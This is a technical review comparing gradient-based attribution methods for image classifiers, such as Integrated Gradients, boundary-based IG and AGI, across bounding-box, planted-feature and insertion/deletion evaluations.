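In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) start from the idea that real images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, that fills only a small part of the space of possible images. Some small changes to a real image follow this surface and produce other plausible images, while others, such as most random noise, lead off it.

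They prove that a network is much less sensitive to small changes off the surface than along it exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the surface. A small change u alters the output by about g·u, where g is the gradient, so if changes off the surface have no effect, the gradient has no component in those directions. They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie along a narrower surface that includes only the parts of the image that carry information about the class.

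Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change, so it isn't obvious why it would have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that because training also rewards correct labels on real images, the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity in other directions and still label those images correctly. They acknowledge that this isn't a proof.

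Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. With three methods of robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Under stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. They judged how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the changes a diffusion model would make to turn a noisy image into a realistic one. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined.

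The decline may be a problem for Wang and colleagues, who report that training against larger changes brings gradients closer to those at the boundary. If this agreement were the main cause of clear maps, more robustness should keep improving them. But Srinivas and colleagues didn't measure the agreement, so it may have declined in their most robust models as well. Clear maps and agreement with the boundary may also have the same cause. If neither the gradient at the input nor the one at the boundary has much of a component off the surface, the two have fewer directions in which to differ.

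### Sparse gradients

Lunk and colleagues explain why robust models' saliency maps often have large values at only a few pixels. If an attacker can shift every pixel by up to ε, a linear score can fall by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training favours gradients for which this sum is small. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but their absolute entries sum to 5 and 7, so this training favours (5, 0), which uses only one feature. If the attacker's limit is instead on the length of the whole change, the two gradients are equally vulnerable.

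They prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many training examples, many hidden units and very small attacks. Among the most accurate classifiers, training selects one with a low average sum of absolute gradient entries, balanced against a measure of the network's complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training and assumes a penalty of comparable strength on large weights.

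In their experiments with deeper networks, larger changes to individual pixels during training made gradients sparser, but ℓ2 training did not. Yet ℓ2 training was used for both the ImageNet model whose saliency maps were closest to BSM and Shah and colleagues' networks that highlighted only the digit. Sparsity therefore can't be the only reason robust models have clearer maps.

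## Comparison on images using object bounding boxes

If robust models have clearer saliency maps partly because their gradients agree with the decision boundary, attributions computed from the boundary should also be clearer for standard models. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well eight attribution methods locate the object in a photograph.

### The experiment

The comparison used 1,500 photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The network classified each photograph correctly, and the bounding box, a rectangle that people had drawn around the object, covered less than 80% of the picture. The methods were tested on two versions of ResNet-50, a standard one and a robust one trained with ℓ2 perturbations.

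Besides the saliency map, BSM, IG from a black image, BIG, AGI, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT, they included gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value. They scored the maps in four ways, the last two of which they devised themselves:

- Overlap is the number of pixels in the box with positive attributions, divided by the number of pixels that are in the box, have a positive attribution, or both.
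- Energy in the box is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- Positive share is the positive attribution inside the box, divided by the sum of the absolute attributions there.
- Concentration rescales the absolute attributions in the box so that they add up to 1, divides each by the pixel's distance from the map's centre of mass, and adds up the results.

For example, suppose an image has 100 pixels, 50 of them in the box. In the box, 30 pixels have an attribution of 2 and the other 20 have −1. Outside it, 10 pixels have an attribution of 1 and the other 40 have 0. The overlap is 30/60 = 0.5, the energy in the box is 60/70 ≈ 0.86 and the positive share is 60/80 = 0.75.

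The table gives the average scores, with the standard model first and the robust model second. Higher is better.

| Method | Overlap | Energy in the box | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| IG | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
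| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 3.94 / 4.25 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 3.93 / 4.34 |

BIG scores higher than IG on every measure for both models. BSM does no better than the ordinary saliency map. The only scores that match or beat BIG's are SmoothGrad's energy on the standard model and AGI's overlap on the robust one.

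### Gains that come from the formula

Positive share and concentration use only the pixels inside the box, so neither measures whether attributions fall on the object. A map with most of its attribution on the background could still score well on both.

BIG's lead is largest in positive share, but that lead also comes partly from how the method works. BIG reaches its baseline by moving against the gradient, which tends to make its attributions positive. In a two-class linear classifier, its positive share would be 1 for any box, even one around empty background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores of BIG and AGI for positive share and concentration may come from the choice of reference point, and suggest that a boundary point filters out noisy features better than a black image does. Comparing the positive share inside the box with the share outside it would help to separate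 these explanations, but they report only the share inside.

A map with more positive values can also have a higher overlap, because this measure counts a faint positive pixel as much as a strong one. Suppose the box covers half the image and half of the map's values are positive, scattered at random. The overlap is then 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, which is the saliency map's score. If 61% of the values are positive, the overlap rises to 0.38, which is BIG's score on the standard model. BIG's lead could therefore come from having more positive values, even if they fall on the object no more often than elsewhere. Overlap can also fail to reflect real improvements. The saliency map's energy in the box rises from 0.47 on the standard model to 0.60 on the robust one, while its overlap stays at 0.33.

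Energy in the box is more informative because, for values scattered at random, it equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, regardless of how many values are positive. If the box covers about half the image, as the saliency map's overlap suggests, IG's score of 0.50 on the standard model is no better than chance and BIG's 0.54 is slightly better than chance.

On the robust model, BIG leads IG by more, 0.74 to 0.65. This fits poorly with the theory behind BIG, because a robust model's gradients should already agree with its boundary. The energy scores don't support the conclusion Wang and colleagues drew in an October 2021 version of the paper, that with robust models, IG would give "effectively identical explanations" with much less computation.

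BIG's lead may also come from its formula, which multiplies the normal vector at the boundary by the average gradient. When the two are nearly equal, as they tend to be in a robust model, this amounts to squaring the slopes, which exaggerates the contrast between them. If the box covers half the image and every slope inside it is 1.5 times as large as those outside, squaring raises the energy in the box from 0.60 to 0.69. This can't explain BIG's lead on the standard model, where the saliency map's energy in the box is no higher than chance. Scoring a squared saliency map, which requires no boundary search, would show how much of the lead on the robust model comes from the boundary itself.

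### Does a closer boundary point help?

Wang and colleagues also ran BIG with PGD as its only boundary search. On the standard model, the scores were the same to two decimal places, which is unsurprising because the other searches hardly shortened the distance to the boundary. On the robust model, energy in the box rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and positive share from 0.92 to 0.96, even though PGD's boundary points were on average about 10% farther away than those from all three searches. Wang and colleagues suggest that gradients in a robust model are less noisy, which helps PGD approximate the nearest boundary. That could explain why PGD does well, but not why finding closer points fails to improve the scores.

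The PGD version of BIG also matched or beat AGI on every measure, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence in favour of a straight path. However, the two methods differ in their endpoints as well as their paths. AGI moves towards randomly chosen rival classes, while this version of BIG stops at the first label change it finds.

### SmoothGrad and class activation maps

SmoothGrad's advantage on the standard model is clearer in another test. Wang and colleagues counted a pixel as highlighted if its attribution exceeded a chosen percentile of the map's absolute values, and measured how often the highlighted area and the box overlapped by more than 50%. SmoothGrad ranked first and BIG second on the standard model, while BIG ranked first on the robust model. Blurring the maps beforehand changed the scores but not the overall ranking.

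Wang and colleagues reply that the comparison with SmoothGrad is unequal. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the gradient of a smoothed model, which is more robust than the original, so SmoothGrad may describe the original less faithfully. They add that SmoothGrad's advantage disappears on the robust model, where smoothing has less to improve. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for BIG, because if a less faithful method can score best on the bounding-box test, a high score isn't evidence of faithfulness.

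Wang and colleagues left out class activation maps for a similar reason. These methods combine the activations of a late layer, often on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Wang and colleagues say that this makes the maps look more concentrated but less faithful to the model's local behaviour, and that such maps generally do better on the threshold test. They recommend class activation maps for locating objects and gradient-based methods for checking whether a network has learned irrelevant features. But a box test measures how well a method locates objects, which by their account is not what gradient-based methods do best.

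### The photograph with two dogs

Wang and colleagues also argue that BIG resolves conflicts between IG maps with different baselines. IG gives no attribution to black pixels with a black baseline or to white pixels with a white one. In photographs of single dogs, more of the dog's pixels received attributions when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, while more of the attribution went to the background when the colours matched.

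The main example is the photograph of two dogs labelled "Labrador retriever", in which BIG attributed the label mainly to the black dog, and only removing that dog changed the label. With a black baseline, IG assigns positive attributions to the white dog's body and a mixture of positive and negative attributions to the black dog. The attributions change with a white baseline, so IG leaves it unclear which dog the network relies on.

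The photograph shows that IG's explanation can depend on the baseline, but it is much weaker evidence for BIG. Wang and colleagues chose the example themselves. They reported only the predicted label, so removing the white dog may have lowered the score for "Labrador retriever" without changing the prediction. The network may also have reacted to the patch that replaced the black dog. Removing a whole dog can't show whether BIG ranks the pixels within that dog correctly.

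Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, warn that comparisons of individual maps are sensitive to the choice of examples. They arrange images so that the correct region is always in the same place, sort a method's maps from best to worst, and average them within bands such as the top 2% and the bottom 2%. They find that methods are fairly consistent over most images but differ widely at the two extremes, and a hand-picked example may come from either extreme.

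### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An attribution method could highlight objects because they stand out in the image, whatever the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by randomising the network's weights. If the attribution map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

Wang and colleagues applied the check to BIG. Starting from the output, they replaced the weights with random numbers, five layers at a time, keeping the overall size of each layer's weights the same. After each step, they computed the rank correlation between the absolute values of the new and original maps. They consider the check passed because the results resemble those Adebayo and colleagues published for other methods. However, the scale of their graph runs from 0.4 to 1, which suggests that the correlation stayed well above zero even after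 they replaced all the weights. Part of BIG's ranking of the pixels may therefore come from the image and the network's architecture rather than training.

The check can reject a method but can't confirm one, since a map of pure noise that changed with the weights would pass. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) also object that randomising the weights creates a different function, so the check doesn't directly test whether a map explains the original network.

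### Is the object the right answer?

Box scores measure the quality of an explanation only if the network bases its prediction on what is inside the box. Wang and colleagues concede in the 2021 version that they found many boxes that missed some of the relevant objects or were too large to isolate the relevant features. They omit this passage from the conference version, though they still call it a "naive assumption" that everything in a box is relevant.

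Even a perfect outline would not solve the problem, because a network can use the background. If it recognises a parachute partly by the sky around it, a faithful map should highlight some sky, and the box test would lower the map's score for this. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out the reverse case, in which an unfaithful map highlights the object although the network relies on its surroundings. Sarpong and Commey describe this as confusing plausibility (agreement with people) with faithfulness to the model.

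*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans for which earlier work had predicted the tumour type from regions outside the tumour. On such data, an attribution map confined to the tumour could leave out the evidence a classifier uses.

Maps that contain no information about the network can also score well against bounding boxes. In *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, a fixed map highlighting the centre of the frame achieved substantial localization scores because the annotated objects tended to be near the centre. Wang and colleagues did not include such a control. Their boxes cover about half the picture on average, so a centred map might score well on their images too.

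Wang and colleagues chose bounding-box measures because they want to explain the label rather than the score, but the box marks what a person considers relevant to the label. When an attribution map falls outside the box, the test doesn't show whether the method failed or the network learned to use the background.

Other localization results give little reason to treat IG from a black image as a strong competitor. Zhuo and Ge measured how well attributions matched known object regions on ImageNet, using an area-under-the-curve score on which a random ranking should get about 0.5. The saliency map scored 0.482 and IG from black 0.536. Using real images as baselines raised IG's score to 0.666, and their own method, IG², reached 0.805. They did not test BIG, but their results show that changing the baseline can improve localization considerably without searching for the nearest boundary.

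### Tests with planted features

A more direct way to test attributions is to control what information the network can use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this by placing geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class, so any attribution to the background is an error. Tests on real photographs require more care, because the network may ignore a clue added to the image and use the original content instead.

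Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They randomly relabeled photographs of two bird species, then altered only the images with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. No network can predict random labels from the birds, so one that does much better than 50% must be using the alteration. Nearly all the attribution should then fall in the altered region. For images without the alteration, it should fall where the alteration would have been, because its absence also indicates the label.

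Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tested, including saliency maps and SmoothGrad, consistently put nearly all the attribution in the right region. The best method, based on Shapley values, put an average of 69% of the attribution there when the region covered 40% of the image. Methods often detected a watermark better than the absence of one. They did not test IG or any boundary-based method.

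This design would be a good test of BIG. In a standard network, the nearest boundary point differs from the image by a faint pattern that may spread far beyond the watermark. If BIG highlighted that pattern instead of the watermark, this would confirm the concern that the smallest image change that alters a label can involve different pixels from those that normally determine the label.

Rao and colleagues control the flow of information instead of the labels. They place four photographs in a grid and connect each part of the network's output to only one of them, so any attribution to the other three is certainly wrong. IG passes almost perfectly because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. BSM and BIG would pass for the same reason, so this test can't show which method is better.

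In an ordinary grid, where the whole network processes all four photographs, IG's positive attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Blurring the IG maps greatly improved their localization, and on one network, IG with enough blurring did better than a standard class activation method. Noise in the map can therefore hide a signal, and BIG's higher scores don't necessarily mean that IG lacks information about the object. But the ordinary grid has the same weakness as bounding boxes, because similar features in another photograph may actually influence the output.

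In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used watermarks to test whether attributions reflect what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none of the training images in the third. Networks trained under the first condition used the watermark as a clue. Their score for separating the classes, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

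The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. For IG and four other methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution the watermarked area received, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. The watermarks also received much less attribution when Clark and colleagues encoded bright areas with smaller numbers, as one would expect of IG from a zero baseline, which multiplies gradients by pixel values. BIG doesn't multiply by brightness, so it might avoid part of this problem, but they did not test it.

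Of the planted-feature tests, the one by Yang and colleagues is closest to BIG because it includes AGI. They retrained networks on images with a small trigger pattern and a false label until the trigger alone could produce that label. An accurate map for the false label should highlight the trigger. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image and checked whether the network stopped predicting the false label. They also measured how much of the trigger each map highlighted.

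In a comparison of nine methods on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SmoothGrad and AGI were the best at locating important features, although AGI's random choice of rival classes made it less stable. Path methods as a group, including IG and AGI, gave more consistent results across the three datasets than saliency maps and other purely gradient-based methods. AGI's success suggests that adversarial searches can help find the features a network relies on. It doesn't establish that the nearest boundary is the right place to start, because AGI usually goes well beyond that boundary.

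A method built on adversarial attacks, such as BIG, may pick out pixels whose replacement lowers the false label's score without restoring the true label's. Yang and colleagues therefore measure both changes. Path methods performed well and consistently on this measure too, but every method was better at lowering the false label's score than at restoring the true label's.

Morasso and colleagues used a boundary baseline on simulated brain images with planted features. But they mainly compared the signs of the attributions, and their images are far simpler than photographs. None of the tests described here that plant features in photographs includes BSM or BIG.

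## Comparison on images by inserting and deleting pixels

Insertion and deletion scores need no bounding boxes or other annotation. They measure how the network's output changes as pixels are inserted or deleted in the order given by an attribution map.

### How the scores work

An insertion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Start from an image without content, such as a black or heavily blurred one. Whatever stands in for the missing pixels is the fill.
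3. Restore the original pixels in ranked order, a batch at a time, and record the probability of the predicted class after each batch.
4. Plot this probability against the share of pixels restored and measure the area under the curve.

Deletion starts from the original photograph and replaces pixels with the fill, starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking makes the probability rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion, so high insertion scores and low deletion scores are better.

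Suppose a photograph has four regions. When they are restored in one map's order, the probability goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area under the curve is 0.69. In another map's order it goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the area is 0.34. The first map's area is larger because its top-ranked region is the one that matters most to the network's prediction.

Inserting and deleting pixels tests how faithful an attribution map is to the model. If a network recognises a parachute partly by the sky, restoring the sky raises the predicted probability of a parachute, so a map that ranks the sky highly scores higher.

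If insertion and deletion use the same fill, deleting pixels from the bottom of a ranking up produces the same images as inserting them from the top down, but in the opposite order. Reversing a ranking therefore swaps its insertion and deletion scores, so a ranking whose two scores are equal does no better than its reverse.

Both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked, so they can't show whether BIG or IG divides the output among the pixels in the right amounts.

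### BIG against IG

Zhu and colleagues compared BIG and IG on three ImageNet networks in the paper that introduced MFABA.

| Network | Insertion: saliency map | Insertion: IG | Insertion: BIG | Deletion: saliency map | Deletion: IG | Deletion: BIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.279 | 0.322 | 0.484 | 0.0445 | 0.0445 | 0.0557 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.291 | 0.0387 | 0.0302 | 0.0485 |
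| VGG16 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.227 | 0.0297 | 0.0249 | 0.0390 |

BIG's insertion score is 1.5 times IG's on Inception-v3 and at least about twice IG's on the other two networks. IG has the better deletion score on all three. The difference between insertion and deletion scores favours BIG on every network, for example by 0.24 to 0.12 on ResNet-50, but mainly because insertion scores vary far more than deletion scores.

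The deletion results deserve less weight. Pan and colleagues, who introduced AGI, warn that very small deletion scores are not very informative, because changing a few pixels can fool a network as an adversarial example does. If a map's top pixels are scattered across the image, deleting them adds speckle everywhere, which may lower the probability even if those pixels carried no evidence for the class.

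Scattering would hurt the same map during insertion, because isolated pixels on a blank background don't look like anything. A noisy map should therefore score low on both measures, as IG does. Rao and colleagues found that blurring IG maps greatly improves their localization, so a simple check would be to blur the IG maps before ranking the pixels. If IG then matched BIG on insertion, BIG's lead would come from smoother maps and not from better evidence about which regions matter.

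Zhu and colleagues also report a third measure, the area under a curve of the network's accuracy against the amount of image information restored. BIG scores higher than IG on Inception-v3 (0.520 to 0.518), but IG scores higher on ResNet-50 (0.482 to 0.476) and VGG16 (0.443 to 0.436). These gaps are much smaller than the insertion gaps, which makes it harder to conclude from the insertion scores that one method is better overall.

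The version of BIG in this test may also differ from the one Wang and colleagues described. Zhu and colleagues limited every method's adversarial search to 50 steps, with a step size of 0.01, whereas Wang and colleagues combined three searches and kept the closest result.

### The saliency map's odd success

Pan and colleagues tested AGI, IG and the saliency map on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The saliency map scored higher than IG on insertion for both Inception-v3 (0.537 vs. 0.294) and ResNet-152 (0.407 vs. 0.262). IG had the best deletion scores, 0.032 and 0.030.

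This is a problem for anyone who treats insertion as the main test, because IG was designed to correct the saliency map's failure under saturation, yet the saliency map scores far higher. The ranking also differs between papers. In Zhu and colleagues' table, IG's insertion score on Inception-v3 is close to the one Pan and colleagues found, but the saliency map's score is only about half of Pan and colleagues' value and falls below IG's.

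The treatment of negative attributions can reverse such an order. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) scored the same maps twice, once ranking pixels by the absolute size of their attributions and once setting negative attributions to zero and ranking only the positive ones. The table gives insertion minus deletion for 1,000 ImageNet images.

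| Network | Ranking | IG | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | absolute size | 0.080 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | positive only | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | absolute size | 0.164 | 0.326 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | positive only | 0.209 | 0.053 |

SmoothGrad has twice IG's score under one rule and about a quarter of it under the other. BIG's attributions are mostly positive, so its ranking of pixels would change little between the two rules. But whether BIG scores higher than a method with mixed-sign attributions could still depend on the rule.

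### AGI's changing position

BIG and AGI both use adversarial examples, but their ranking on insertion changes with the model, even within one paper. In Zhu and colleagues' table, BIG scores higher on Inception-v3, while AGI scores higher on ResNet-50 (0.370 to 0.291) and VGG16 (0.291 to 0.227).

AGI's own settings can account for differences of this size. On Inception-v3, where BIG leads by 0.02, Pan and colleagues found that AGI's insertion score rose from 0.408 with one rival class to 0.503 with five, 0.532 with ten and 0.561 with twenty. Its deletion score worsened slightly over the same range, from 0.043 to 0.048.

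AGI's ranking changed again in later papers. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) puts AGI ahead of MFABA on Inception-v3, reversing the order in the MFABA paper. MFABA's score hardly changed between the two papers, while AGI's rose by more than 0.1, so the most likely cause is that the testers ran AGI differently. *FRInGe* (2026) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also include AGI. All five papers report insertion scores for Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

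| Test | IG | AGI | BIG | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (2021) | 0.294 | 0.561 | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues (2023) | 0.322 | 0.463 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| *Enhancing Model Interpretability* (2024) | – | 0.572 | – | 0.538 |
| *FRInGe* (2026) | 0.647 | 0.573 | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 0.307 | 0.310 | – | – |

AGI scores almost twice as high as IG in the 2021 test, ties with it in one 2026 test and scores lower in the other. In *FRInGe*, which used a blurred fill, IG beats AGI on both insertion and deletion for Inception-v3 and for ResNets of four sizes. Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the images, fills and settings differ. But if insertion measures a stable property of the methods, their order should be the same in every row, and it changes. BIG's lead over IG comes from one row, so a different set-up might shrink or reverse it too.

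### Newer path methods

Kim and colleagues compare ten methods on three datasets and three networks. The method they label "BIG" is Blur IG, a method from 2020 whose path runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp original. It doesn't search for a decision boundary. Of the methods in their tables, AGI is the most similar to boundary-based integrated gradients.

Their own method, Spectral IG, changes the path and keeps the black baseline. It uses a singular value decomposition to break the difference between the baseline and the image into a sum of simple patterns. It adds the strongest patterns first, so coarse shapes tend to appear before fine texture. Spectral IG takes only about 16% longer to run than IG.

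The next table gives their insertion-minus-deletion scores on ImageNet. Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest slopes first, and SAMP searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels.

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| AGI | 0.164 | 0.226 | 0.217 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
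| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG also leads in four of the six tests on photographs of pets and flowers. AGI beats IG in only two of the nine tests, both on ImageNet. On flowers with ResNet-18, AGI scores 0.014 and IG scores 0.177. AGI's score means that its ranking of the pixels is barely better than the same ranking reversed.

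In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Kim and colleagues ran IG on ResNet-18 with three baselines. IG scored 0.156 from a black image, 0.272 from an image of average colour and 0.304 from a blurred copy of the input. Blurring takes almost no computation, yet it nearly doubled IG's score compared with the black image. Zhu and colleagues found a proportionally similar gain on ResNet-50 when they replaced IG from its usual baseline with BIG. IG from a blurred image would therefore be a fairer comparison for BIG than IG from a black one.

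*FRInGe* follows a curved path that moves the network's output towards a target prediction in which every class has the same probability. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.581 on insertion, about the same as SmoothGrad (0.582) and below Blur IG (0.621). IG scored 0.481 and AGI 0.423. The paper notes that the blurred fill may favour Blur IG, whose path consists of blurred images. FRInGe was also tuned partly on the images used for the test.

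The same paper includes a score that depends on the size of attributions. It measures how closely the rise in the network's confidence matches the attribution restored so far, so a map can score worse if its amounts are wrong, even if it ranks the pixels correctly. IG also scores better than AGI on this measure for all five networks mentioned above.

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, averages the network's output over many noisy images at each point of the path and reduces the noise as the path approaches the photograph. When only positive attributions were counted, it scored 0.234 on ResNet-50, and the next best method scored 0.104. When the absolute sizes of the attributions were used, it scored 0.196, just behind Blur IG at 0.199. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as IG.

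### Vision transformers

On ViT-B/16, Reveal-IG ranked first under both rules, with 0.377 and 0.495. Blur IG was second both times, with 0.366 and 0.269. The broad order of the methods was similar to that on ResNet-50, but this comparison included no method that searches for a boundary.

*Enhancing Model Interpretability* reports results for two such methods on MaxViT-T, a network that combines convolutions with attention.

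| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.645 | 0.198 |
| MFABA | 0.441 | 0.358 |

The deletion scores on MaxViT-T are several times higher than on the paper's convolutional networks, where both methods score between 0.04 and 0.07. MaxViT-T evidently keeps recognising the object after many of the highest-ranked pixels have been deleted. The gap between the two methods is also much wider than on Inception-v3, although both comparisons use adversarial searches. BIG's results on convolutional networks are therefore a weak guide to its performance on transformers.

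### The fill is a baseline too

The dispute over baselines also applies to insertion and deletion, because the missing pixels must be filled with some value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show this in *Back to the Baseline* with a linear model, for which they can work out which ranking gets the best possible score.

On a linear model with a zero fill, deleting feature i removes xᵢwᵢ from the score. Deleting the features with the largest xᵢwᵢ first lowers the score fastest, and IG from a zero baseline ranks the features in this order, so no method can beat it in this case.

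The same reasoning applies to any fixed fill b. Replacing xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is IG's attribution from the baseline b. So no method can beat IG when the fill equals IG's baseline. This also holds for BIG, which is IG with the nearest boundary point as its baseline.

The earlier classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, has a score of 18 at the input (9, −1). For this input, IG from zero ranks x₁ first and BIG ranks x₂ first.

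| Fill | Score after deleting x₁ first | Score after deleting x₂ first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −9 | 22 | IG from zero |
| Nearest boundary point (6.84, −3.88) | 11.52 | 6.48 | BIG |

When deleted features are set to zero, deleting BIG's first choice, x₂, raises the score, because x₂ is negative and counts against the class. When they are set to their values at the boundary point, deleting x₂ first lowers the score faster. Each ranking is right for particular replacement values, and neither is more faithful to the classifier in general.

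The choice of fill therefore matters for Zhu and colleagues' result, but their description of the scores doesn't specify it. If they used black, BIG won on insertion even though that fill should favor IG from black, which would make the result more impressive. A blurred fill would not give IG from black this advantage.

Picard and colleagues also consider a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of erasing it. On average, this changes the score by half the feature's weight, whatever the input's value, so the best order depends only on the weights and no longer on IG from zero. They conclude that the saliency map and SmoothGrad are optimal, but this holds only for noise that lowers the feature values. Noise that raises them increases the score wherever the weight is positive, so the best deletion order is reversed.

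Deep networks behave similarly. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the test with different fills, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and they found the same instability on a vision transformer.

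### Images outside the training data

Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings on the ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues suggest that this is because insertion relies more on images unlike the training data, which would not make it the better test. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images.

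An insertion test begins with an image unlike anything in training, so a method scores well if its first few pixels make the image something the network can process. A compact patch of an object might reach that point sooner than an equal number of equally important pixels spread over the picture, and BIG's high insertion scores could reflect this advantage. Making the image recognizable to the network is not the same as identifying the evidence behind the original prediction. On the vision transformer, even the ranking of methods by insertion score changed somewhat with the fill.

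No fill that Picard and colleagues tested solves the problem. The fills that removed more information from the image also made it more unusual, and some supposedly empty images still led the ResNet to predict a class with high confidence. Filling the gaps with a generative model produces more natural images but can restore the deleted evidence. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the test deletes the snow and the generator paints it back in, the probability hardly falls, even though the map correctly marked the snow as important.

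One proposed fill is an image optimised separately for each network so that all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. It offers a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image ordinary, but a comparison across networks then uses a different fill for each one.

Kim and colleagues use insertion minus deletion because they expect the subtraction to cancel the biases that altered images introduce. Picard and colleagues tested the same difference with ten fills and twelve methods, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill. The subtraction can remove an error common to both scores, but the two scores get most of their area from different images.

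ROAR deals with unusual images by retraining. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset and trains a new network on the results, so that the fill is part of the training data. The more accuracy falls, the more useful the deleted pixels were. In Kim and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, Spectral IG caused the largest fall, to about 30% accuracy with half the pixels deleted. But because the retrained network is a different one, ROAR shows which pixels carry information about the class, not necessarily the ones the original network relied on.

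Kim and colleagues also used ROAD, a test designed to prevent the shape of the deleted area from revealing the class. Spectral IG ranked first and Blur IG second on all three ImageNet networks. Agreement between tests with different weaknesses is better evidence than a high score on one test, and BIG's lead over IG on insertion lacks such agreement.

### Separating the boundary from the formula

Zhu and colleagues' scores show that, in their set-up, restoring pixels in BIG's order brings back the predicted class sooner than restoring them in IG's order, but not that the decision boundary is the reason.

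As with the bounding-box scores, a squared saliency map would be a useful control for BIG. Squaring doesn't change how the slopes rank by absolute size, so for insertion and deletion the control is a saliency map of the margin ranked that way.

Existing evidence is mixed on how well this control would do. Pan and colleagues' saliency maps scored far above IG on insertion. Murphy and Shrestha summed ordinary gradients over the three colour channels and ranked pixels by the absolute value of the sum. This ranking scored 0.021 on ResNet-50, well below IG's 0.080. Scoring BIG, this control and IG from a blurred baseline on the same images, with several fills, would show whether finding the boundary improves the ranking enough to justify the search.
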